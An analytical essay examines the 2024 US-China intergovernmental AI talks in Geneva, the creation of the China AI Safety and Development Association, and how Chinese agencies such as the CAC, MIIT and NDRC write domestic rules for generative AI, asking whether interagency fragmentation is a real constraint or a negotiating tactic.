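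Asia Society disagrees about the Americans, considering technical expertise "sorely lacking in Geneva" and describing the channel as the work of generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff. The public lists don't fully support either description. In *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, Watson (2024) named two leaders of the American delegation, Tarun Chhabra, the council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Both specialized in technology policy, which is different from testing models. The Commerce Department housed the government's main team of model testers, then called the US AI Safety Institute, but Watson did not say whether any of them went.

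The Chinese delegation included three agencies with technical responsibilities: the CAC, MIIT and MOST. The claim that China sent foreign policy experts is therefore true of the delegation's leaders but not of the whole group. If people who understood model testing sat behind a diplomat who did most of the talking, the gap between expertise and authority may have affected the conversation even though the right agencies were present. Showing this would require a record of who spoke and on what, which is not in either readout.

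### Two versions of the meeting

The two governments published separate summaries. The MFA's North American department released the Chinese one on its WeChat blog, and Geopolitechs translated it.

| Subject | White House | Chinese MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Risks | The two sides exchanged perspectives on AI safety and risk management | The two sides presented their views on risks and governance, and both recognized that AI brings risks as well as opportunities |
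| Development | AI should benefit developing and developed countries | The two sides described how they use AI for economic and social development |
| Global rules | Build a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the UN the leading role and form widely accepted standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |
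| New commitments | None | None |

Each government left out the other's complaint. PBS noted that Watson did not explain what misuse the Americans meant. Geopolitechs guessed that they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and added that the administration had to consider its domestic audience before an election. The Chinese complaint was also brief, but RSIS had no doubt that it concerned export controls.

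The timing probably made the complaint sharper. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that Washington was considering restricting exports of the most advanced AI models, on top of existing chip controls. The Americans were therefore considering limiting China's access to frontier models while inviting it to discuss their dangers. Sullivan has since said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

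The wording on global rules reflects another disagreement. Beijing wanted the UN, where developing countries have a strong voice, to be the main forum. Geopolitechs observes that the Americans did not say whether they supported this and used "consensus" rather than words like "rules" and "standards". Each government wanted the forum where it expected to have more influence, which is enough to explain these differences without bureaucratic fragmentation.

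Sullivan's account of a different meeting makes it a little less likely that China's protest about the technology controls was a cover for something else, though it could still have been. He discussed economics and national security with Chinese officials in Beijing in August 2024. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, a reporter asked him about Chinese requests to change the restrictions, and he said that the Chinese position in the room was consistent with what China had said publicly (Sullivan, 2024).

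Chinese commentators gave the same explanation. In *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University accused Washington of turning AI into a weapon to preserve its lead. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did not expect American hardliners to change. Both men work at state institutions and had strong reason to blame the Americans, so their agreement with the MFA adds little evidence.

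### What the Chinese side would and would not discuss

The most detailed account comes from four people who attended, probably on the American side. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese sought to reverse the controls and proposed considering joint research and development projects. If so, they asked for something the American official had publicly ruled out before the talks.

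None of these accounts describes a Chinese official declining a subject for lack of authority or asking for time to consult another ministry. Both main readings would lead one to expect some sign of such behavior, the constraint reading because officials would reach the limits of their instructions and the tactical reading because they would use those limits as an excuse. The Chinese instead seem to have said that the American subject was unimportant and that they preferred another. The joint research proposal also counts slightly against the constraint reading, because such projects would have involved several of the agencies present. But a proposal is much easier to agree on than a program, and Beijing may have known that the Americans would refuse.

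Fragmentation does not easily explain why the Chinese dismissed loss of control, because discussing it would not have required anyone to promise anything. Sullivan thinks they were sincere. In his view, Chinese leaders were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) and more interested in spreading AI through the economy, so extreme risks seemed abstract to them.

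Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in general AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that leading Chinese laboratories have complained of lacking the computing power to compete. His evidence is mostly from 2026 and concerns engineers rather than the officials who went to Geneva. Even if he is right, pretending not to care is a different tactic from using divisions between agencies as an excuse.

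Conversations outside government support the view that the two sides simply cared about different things. The Geopolitechs analysis describes several discussions among Chinese and American experts that its author joined in the months before Geneva. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned with their country's right to develop AI and the scope of American sanctions. Some thought China was already ahead in regulation and doubted that Washington would regulate at all.

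These experts could take an interest in runaway AI without a ministry's permission, yet they differed along much the same lines as the officials. Chinese scholars close to the government may repeat its priorities. But some Chinese agencies were already working on AI risk. In September 2024, four months after the Geneva talks, TC260 and CNCERT published the first version of the national risk framework under the CAC's guidance. The CAC could therefore probably have said more about risk than the delegation as a whole chose to.

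Poor preparation may have made things worse. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. But Han reported that the governments had held several conversations about the agenda beforehand. Both accounts can be true if those conversations never settled whether to include export controls. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work.

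Open disagreement therefore explains the meeting better than either reading of fragmentation. But the meeting could not show whether the Chinese agencies would have supported a commitment that Beijing wanted. A better test would have been an American offer that Beijing valued, such as easing chip controls in return for safety measures. If Beijing had welcomed the offer and its agencies had then failed to agree on the measures, the constraint reading would have gained real support. Singer writes that such a "chips for safety" deal was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. Because of the 2024 rejection, nobody learned what the Chinese side could deliver.

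### Why no second round followed

Three months later, both governments still expected to meet again. After Wang and Sullivan met in Beijing in late August, the Chinese side announced that they had agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* and Xinhua's *Wang Yi, Jake Sullivan discuss new round of interaction* (2024). Sullivan was slightly more cautious, referring to "work towards another round". Beijing's public statement counts against the idea that it was trying to end the dialogue, but without a date the statement committed it to very little.

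Several explanations fit the failure to hold a second meeting before Biden left office in January 2025. The Chinese may have felt little urgency, as Sullivan's account suggests. They may have preferred to wait for the American election, since Sullivan said in August that they recognized elections and transitions as sensitive periods. Coordinating six agencies may also have taken time, though it had not prevented the first meeting. Biden and Xi did reach one agreement on AI in those months, affirming in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

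The longer gap in the talks began on the American side. A week after Geneva, RSIS warned that a Trump administration might suspend them. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the talks but found that it had little interest and took a far more laissez-faire approach to AI. The two governments did not hold another official dialogue on AI until September 2026. Sullivan has an obvious reason to blame his successors, but the renewed interest in 2026 supports his account. It came after Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software weaknesses, alarmed officials in both capitals.

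Asia Society argues that the channel did not survive the change of government primarily because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it, rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Such staff are easily lost when the US administration changes. Chhabra worked for the White House, and Center's position at the State Department disappeared along with the channel. On this view, an agreement between model-testing bodies might have lasted longer, because their staff would have had reasons to stay in touch whoever was president.

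The later history of the US AI Safety Institute supports only part of this argument. The institute survived the change of administration and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Asia Society itself reports that American officials, including the center's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. A technical body that outlasts an administration may still not be allowed to talk to its Chinese counterparts. China also had no equivalent government body for the institute to talk to in 2024, and the officials who had gone to Geneva could not have created one by themselves.

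## The attempt to create a Chinese AI safety institute, 2024–2025

A week after the Geneva talks, a group of governments at an AI summit in Seoul agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. These are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States had announced the first two in November 2023. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China had no institute then and did not present an equivalent until February 2025. Beijing apparently wanted to take part, so this may be a rare case in which fragmentation kept China from getting something it wanted.

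### A condition for joining

A vice minister from MOST led China's delegation to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. China signed the summit's declaration, which supported an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. Chinese representatives also went to Seoul, but China was not among the countries that committed to the new network, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

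Sheehan writes in a footnote that China did not want to be left out, and that foreign AI policy contacts told it that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. He does not identify these contacts, so it is unclear whether they spoke for the American hosts. He adds that some leading Chinese scientists and policy experts then began pressing their government to create an institute.

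*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the same campaign through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. In June 2024 several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. A month later the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some observers took this as a sign that an institute was coming. But the party listed the goal with public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and its official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, so it may have meant only ordinary domestic regulation.

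### The competition to own it

Several bodies had a plausible claim to become the institute. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest 2024) identified the five Chinese organizations whose work most resembled that of the British and American institutes. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and MIIT's think tank CAICT already did some technical research, standards work and international cooperation. The other two were more specialized. The CAC's standards committee, TC260, wrote safety standards, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance organized exchanges with foreigners. Choosing any one of the five would have raised its backers above those of the other four.

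According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese stakeholders seemed to be debating what form the institute should take, who should lead it and who should belong. Several groups appeared to be bidding for the role. New safety institutes opened in Shanghai in July and in Beijing in September, and websites appeared that purported to represent a national institute. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led the new Beijing institute. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The national body later used that name in Chinese, but in late October and early November experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced one.

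Sheehan was told that parts of the government bureaucracy competed through the late summer and autumn to own the institute, and that they eventually opted for an association of existing organizations. He does not say which parts of the bureaucracy competed. Singer and colleagues describe bids by institutions in Beijing and Shanghai rather than a contest between ministries.

The public evidence for a contest between ministries therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to one analyst. The two accounts are also not fully independent, because Sheehan works at the Carnegie Endowment, which published the study by Singer and colleagues, and he commented on their drafts. They may have interviewed some of the same people. Some interviewees may have lobbied for the institute, which would give them a reason to blame the bureaucracy for the delay.

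### What China presented in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has eight members: BAAI, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

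Several of the people behind the association had warned about extreme AI risks for years. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's governance institute and advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, became the association's public champion, although its website did not list her. Singer and colleagues expect the association to matter mainly by giving such people more influence within China.

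CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all test models. Some tests check for output that embarrasses the Chinese government, and others check for dangerous abilities, such as advising users on how to make hazardous chemicals. CCID was the most surprising member because it has little connection to AI safety. It belongs to MIIT, does research for the government and coordinates more than twenty industry organizations. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may represent industrial development to balance the members most worried about risk.

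MIIT has two of the association's eight places, through CAICT and CCID, while no body under the CAC has one. Sheehan and others heard that the association sits under the NDRC. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by Singer and his co-authors, reports that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs the association. The NDRC and MIIT may therefore have prevailed over the CAC in the competition. But the CAC may never have asked for a place, because TC260 writes standards and would be an odd member of a research network.

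The association's network structure only partly spared the government from choosing one institution over others. Singer and colleagues say it avoided that choice, but the new Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes are not members, as DigiChina noted. Zeng Yi is nevertheless listed among the association's experts.

### How much the delay shows

Rivalry between agencies would be hard to explain as a pretence if it made Beijing miss the first meeting of a network it wanted to join. This argument requires that the leadership wanted the seat, that rivalry caused the delay in creating an institute, and that an institute would have given China a real chance of admission. Even if each condition were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be only about one in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

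Beijing probably did want a seat in the network, but not strongly. China has sent representatives to every AI safety summit, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. However, the pressure for an institute came from experts, and neither Sheehan nor Singer and colleagues report that Xi or any other top leader told the ministries to have one ready by November. China also prefers to discuss AI governance at the UN, and the network was outside it.

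China also did not need an institute to attend the more prestigious summits. Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders thought their invitation to Bletchley had come at the last minute, but that they received an early, leader-level invitation to Paris. In San Francisco, China missed a place in a technical group, which probably mattered more to Chinese scientists than to Xi. Agencies are likely to quarrel over a minor benefit until someone senior steps in, so the delay in creating an institute does not show that they could hold up something Xi badly wanted.

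The timing is also weaker evidence of rivalry than it appears. China was slower than Britain and the United States, but France and India announced their equivalents only in January 2025, a month before China did. A government can take more than a year to set up such a body without unusual conflict among its ministries.

France's membership also raises doubts about the condition China had been given. France belonged to the network from its first meeting, two months before it announced its institute. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so France presumably took part through such an office. If a friendly country could join without an institute, politics may have mattered more than whether China had one.

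According to DigiChina, observers at the time had three explanations for China's absence. Bureaucratic friction, or the lack of any precedent for such a body, may have slowed Beijing. The organizers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. This fear would have been reasonable, because China had been offered only the chance to be considered. Even a perfectly united government might have waited for Paris, where the hosts had already invited China's leaders and where CnAISDA later appeared.

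An institute alone would probably not have made China a full member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Time reported that the US Commerce and State departments brought the network together. Its purpose was technical collaboration, which Washington had ruled out with China before the Geneva talks. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) names only Italy and Germany as further potential members, because they had signed the Seoul statement.

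The American government had changed by the time of the Paris summit, so the Trump administration's coolness toward CnAISDA is weak evidence of how Biden's officials would have treated a Chinese institute that was ready in time. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The following month, Washington put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts American trade with the organizations on it.

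What China's leaders believed about their chance of admission matters more for choosing between the readings than the actual chance. If they thought an institute would get China admitted, and could not get their agencies to agree on one by November, then fragmentation constrained them even if they were wrong about the Americans. No one has published evidence of what they believed. The case therefore gives the constraint reading modest support. Rivalry between agencies probably delayed an institute that Beijing wanted, though perhaps did not want very much.

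### Whether a loose association suited Beijing

CnAISDA can also be explained as a tactic. An association of research bodies can attend meetings, learn how foreigners test models and make China look cooperative, without being able to promise anything. Its unclear official status may help, because it can speak for China when that is useful, and the government can otherwise treat its statements as the views of scholars. In a milder version of this argument, Singer and colleagues write that the design represents China abroad without placing safety requirements on Chinese developers, and leaves the party free to decide later who should regulate frontier models.

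Like the Chinese association, the foreign institutes could not bind their governments, and the network existed for technical exchange. Canada, France and India also assembled their equivalents from existing organizations. An association was therefore a normal way to join, and Beijing's choice of one is weak evidence that it wanted to avoid commitments.

CnAISDA's lack of resources is more telling. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. A body meant to change how Chinese companies behave would presumably have started with a website in Chinese.

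CnAISDA was evidently created for a foreign audience, but that does not make it an excuse for avoiding talks. To use it that way, Beijing would have to refuse a request by citing the association's lack of authority, and neither Sheehan nor Singer and colleagues describe such a refusal. The association also gives foreign governments a clear point of contact, which a government trying to avoid discussion would have less reason to provide.

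Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thinks the arrangement was deliberate. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues 2026), he argues that Beijing often relies on overlapping institutions for strategic technologies, and compares AI safety with semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. But repeated bargaining among agencies could produce this pattern as easily as a plan could. Triolo was also writing more than a year after the launch, when an improvised compromise could already look deliberate.

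The combined reading fits both Triolo's account and Sheehan's. Beijing may have settled for an association in 2024 because its agencies were competing, and may have kept that arrangement because it was convenient. The leadership's wishes should be easier to see after 2024, as Chinese officials became more worried about frontier models and had more reason to put someone in charge of testing them.

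### CnAISDA and frontier testing in 2026

CnAISDA is still mainly a forum. In July 2025 it reissued a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024 through an industry alliance guided by MIIT. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was not among its signatories.

On July 18, 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that more than 70 people came, including members of delegations from the United States, Britain, Singapore and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how well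 organizations manage AI safety. The account lists the same eight CnAISDA members as in 2025 and describes CnAISDA as China's representative in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. Participants also discussed what role such institutes should play, which China had apparently not yet decided for CnAISDA.

Other Chinese bodies have meanwhile expanded their testing. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, though it covers data leaks and false answers as well as more serious dangers. CAICT launched its own safety evaluations for 2026. Beijing's city government opened a testing center for data and AI security in March (*Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, Beijing Municipal Government, 2026).

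The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the most capable of these testers. It trains large models itself, so its engineers know how to examine a model's internal workings and training as well as its answers. But this also means it would be judging its competitors. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

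Outside testing of frontier risks remains largely voluntary. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has an AI governance institute in Beijing, says that frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The CAC's mandatory tests were designed mainly for content.

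No Chinese body had clear authority to evaluate frontier risk in July 2026, according to Asia Society. Official statements since then suggest that the system is still being built. The NDRC's work report for 2026 called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to AI Safety China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin was still calling for the "swift establishment" of such a system, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported. The same week, the government issued a third version of its AI safety framework.

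Inattention by top leaders is now a less convincing explanation than it was in 2024, because Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Rival agencies may still be blocking one another, but the leadership may also be reluctant to create an evaluator that could slow Chinese companies. Graylin and colleagues report that regulators still focus on controlling information and that developers already find the existing rules burdensome.

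Asia Society thinks the talks with the United States could push Beijing to concentrate frontier testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give that group real authority. If Beijing did this soon after an attractive American offer, it would suggest the leadership could have ended the 2024 rivalry whenever it wanted. If Xi ordered the change and the agencies still spent another autumn competing for control, that would be much better evidence that the fragmentation is real than the missed meeting in San Francisco.

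## How the same agencies make rules for AI models at home

In 2023, Chinese agencies agreed on binding rules for chatbots within three months of the first public draft. The same agencies apparently competed over a safety institute a year later. Domestic rulemaking involves the same agencies and technology as the talks with Washington but no foreign government, so it helps show what fragmentation does by itself. Whether the fragmentation is real or tactical, agencies can move quickly where one clearly leads, so subjects without a clear leader are more informative.

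### Three months from draft to final text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On April 11, 2023, the CAC alone issued draft rules for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. It took comments until May 10 and approved a revised version internally on May 23. On July 10, it issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services jointly with the NDRC, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Education and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on August 15. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the turnaround unusually quick.

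The draft was severe. It required providers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, according to DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Developers could hardly do this for models trained on text from millions of websites. In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, legal researchers Sun and Zeng compared the draft with the final text and found that many of the changes helped developers.

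| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI as well as services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Banned output | Prevent it from recurring within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it, remove it and report it to the CAC |
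| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Penalties set by the measures | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service |
| Support for industry | One short article | Three articles, covering computing power, shared training data and new applications |

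Some changes made the rules stricter. The final measures also cover foreign services that people in China can reach, and they let the CAC arrange to have them blocked.

Rules with more signatories did not take longer to finalize. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms had four signatories and took 126 days from draft to final text in 2021. Its rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media had three signatories and took 301 days in 2022. The generative AI measures had seven signatories and took 90 days.

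These intervals don't include the work done before a draft is published. The CAC normally circulates a draft among its own bureaus and then to other ministries before publishing it, and consults the ministries again afterwards. It had also been studying related technologies since 2019, with help from MIIT's think tank CAICT, and could reuse parts of its earlier rules. Even so, the agencies produced binding rules for a technology that had surprised them only a little over seven months after ChatGPT's release.

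### What the agencies may have bargained over

Sheehan's 2023 study came out on the day the agencies issued the final measures, so it cannot explain the changes to the draft. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan examined the two earlier sets of rules and left the generative AI measures for a later paper.

One change to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms looks like a bargain between agencies. The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust authority, did not sign the draft but signed the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair business practices. Sheehan thinks the antitrust authority probably asked for the ban, and that the CAC accepted it to win another agency's support.

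Sheehan also finds a good deal of influence from outside the government. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and some of them write parts of it. Companies try to influence the wording too. In 2020 Tencent's research institute promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfakes". The CAC later adopted the term, though Sheehan could not establish how it reached the drafters.

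Similar bargaining may explain the 2023 changes. The new articles on computing power, data and industrial applications match the responsibilities of the NDRC, MIIT and MOST, none of which had signed the draft. But Sun and Zeng attribute the changes to comments from legal experts, companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and research institutes affiliated with bodies such as MIIT. The leadership had also become more worried about falling behind the United States, so the CAC may have softened the rules without much pressure from other agencies.

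If the agencies did bargain, they reached agreement by weakening the rules rather than delaying them. Chinese negotiators could not as easily settle differences between agencies by weakening a deal with the United States, because Washington would also have to accept the weaker version.

### What a developer has to do before release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually goes through two procedures. The first is registering its algorithm in a registry created by the 2021 rules. Those rules require a company to register within ten working days of starting a service, so the registry was originally a record of algorithms already in use. The company describes the algorithm and its purpose, lists the datasets used to train it and uploads a security self-assessment. The CAC publishes only a small part of this information.

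The second procedure applies to generative AI and is much harder. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, described it in *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* (2024) after interviewing Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The company submits its security assessment, user agreement, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also gives the CAC's provincial office accounts for testing the model before release. If the regulators dislike the results, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside organizations to do the testing.

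A national standard sets pass marks for training data and model answers. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates the final version, which took effect in November 2025. Before collecting training data from a source, a developer must check a random sample, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer must check again after collecting the data. At least 90 percent of the finished model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed types of risk. The model must refuse plainly extreme questions but answer all others, so a developer cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

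According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a company that advises on compliance, developers need to prepare at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. They also need 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not.

Experts have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made registration work more like a license. Bit Wise concludes that the authorities can keep a public chatbot offline, which supports Sheehan's view. However, companies never formally fail, because they can keep changing their models and trying again.

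The CAC had reportedly approved filings from eleven companies by early September 2023, and it had accepted 190 models by August 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a total of 796 services by the end of February 2026. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* puts the figure at 988 by the end of June, an increase of about 48 a month. Another 598 applications had gone through a simpler registration because they used a model the CAC had already cleared. These totals don't show how demanding the tests are, because the CAC does not publish how many companies gave up or how long the others waited.

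China already has much of what it would need to keep a promise to test public chatbots before release. The CAC can examine a model, demand changes and delay its launch, so a Chinese negotiator who offered such a promise could not credibly claim that the state lacks this power over companies.

The power covers frontier risks only partly. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could run a dangerous model internally without going through this process. A company could also launch a product abroad while it waited for approval at home. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, other people can run it without relying on any service that the CAC could suspend.

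The system also needs less coordination than the seven signatures suggest. The April 2023 draft relied on an older security assessment that involved both the CAC and the police. According to Bit Wise, the CAC alone has been responsible for enforcement since the final measures appeared. The other agencies had to accept the rules but do not have to agree on each model.

The CAC can also change the system without reopening the agreement among the signatories. The rules it inherited described registration after launch, but the CAC turned this into an examination before launch. "Practice started first," one lawyer told Bit Wise, "and then formal law-making may follow later." An agreement with Washington, by contrast, would probably require the agencies to accept a clear obligation before anyone knew how it would work in practice.

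### Rules that no single agency owns

China has moved much more slowly on a general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft for the national legislature. Sheehan expected a draft in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. More than three years after the announcement, China still has no such law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised on November 3, 2026, to speed up work on a comprehensive law. Earlier that year the justice minister had promised only faster research on AI legislation.

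Fragmentation could explain much of this delay. A general law would probably have to settle which agency leads on AI, whereas regulators can leave that open when they write rules for one technology at a time. The CAC might lose influence to the NDRC, and each ministry would have reason to protect its powers.

But the delay could also be deliberate. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defend China's practice of regulating particular uses first and passing a national law when conditions are ready. They argue that narrow rules suit industries with very different risks, and that experience with those rules will improve the eventual law. Both scholars work at state institutions and may be making a stalled project sound intentional. Still, China regulated the internet in a similar way, with narrow rules years before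 the Cybersecurity Law.

The legislature can move faster. On November 6, 2026, three days after Wang spoke, it ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China had signed the agreement less than four months earlier. This comparison somewhat supports the view that priorities matter more than procedure, but joining an organization that Beijing had promoted is much easier than dividing authority over a whole industry.

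The ethics review rules also took years. MOST published a draft on the ethics of science and technology in July 2021. In March 2022, the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their version, which singled out AI, the life sciences and medicine. The detailed rules on mandatory reviews followed in 2025, according to Sheehan, with MIIT leading instead of MOST. Developers must now review the ethics of their technology as well as complete the two filings, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

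The 2023 reorganization had already moved MOST toward research strategy, and MIIT's closer ties to industry made it a reasonable choice to oversee companies, so the change of leadership need not mean that MOST lost a struggle with MIIT. The case shows that Beijing can get a binding rule by giving an unfinished project to another agency, but that this can take about four years, a long time in frontier AI. The agencies might have finished the ethics rules sooner if top leaders had wanted them urgently.

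Urgency can push separate agencies to act together. In September 2020, a Chinese magazine caused a public outcry by describing how delivery companies' algorithms set such short deadlines that couriers ran red lights and died in traffic. Working conditions, competition and online algorithms fall under different agencies, and the subject had little to do with the CAC's main work on political content. Yet in July 2021 the CAC and the antitrust authority led seven agencies in issuing guidance on couriers' rights. By the end of the year, the rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to protect workers' pay and rest. Advisers on those rules told Sheehan that the article had prompted this requirement.

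This episode is modest evidence against the view that fragmentation is a real constraint, because several agencies acted within a year on an issue that none of them controlled. But the requirements were vague, and the agencies did not have to develop a difficult test or share national security secrets. Their agreement on couriers' rights is therefore weaker evidence that they could agree on how to measure a model's ability to help build a weapon.

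A closer comparison would be the restrictions on foreign access to China's strongest models that Beijing was considering in July 2026. *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, links them to Chinese concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The restrictions would probably involve MOFCOM, the CAC, MIIT and the security ministries, and could conflict with Beijing's open-weight strategy.

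The proposal could help distinguish the two readings because it overlaps with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. If the agencies agreed on strict limits for China's own reasons but claimed to be divided when Washington asked for similar ones, that would support the tactical reading. If they could not agree even on limits that the leadership wanted, that would support the constraint reading. A decision to keep the models open would fit neither reading especially well, because Beijing might value foreign users more than the added security.

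### Whether the CAC is moving beyond content

Most of the quick rules concern content, which the CAC clearly controls and the party cares about deeply, so it is hard to tell whether they came quickly because one agency led or because leaders considered them urgent. Rules on extreme risks would be better evidence on the constraint reading, because these risks cross several agencies' responsibilities. Testing models for cyberattack risks might need help from the police and the intelligence service, and testing for biological misuse would need specialists that an internet regulator is unlikely to employ.

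The existing tests would be hard to adapt to these dangers. A 90 percent pass rate may be reasonable for insulting or politically unwelcome answers, each of which usually does limited harm, but it would be useless for instructions on making a pathogen, because one accurate answer could be enough. The regulator would need experts to judge how much a model helps a determined person, and some of the test material would be dangerous to share.

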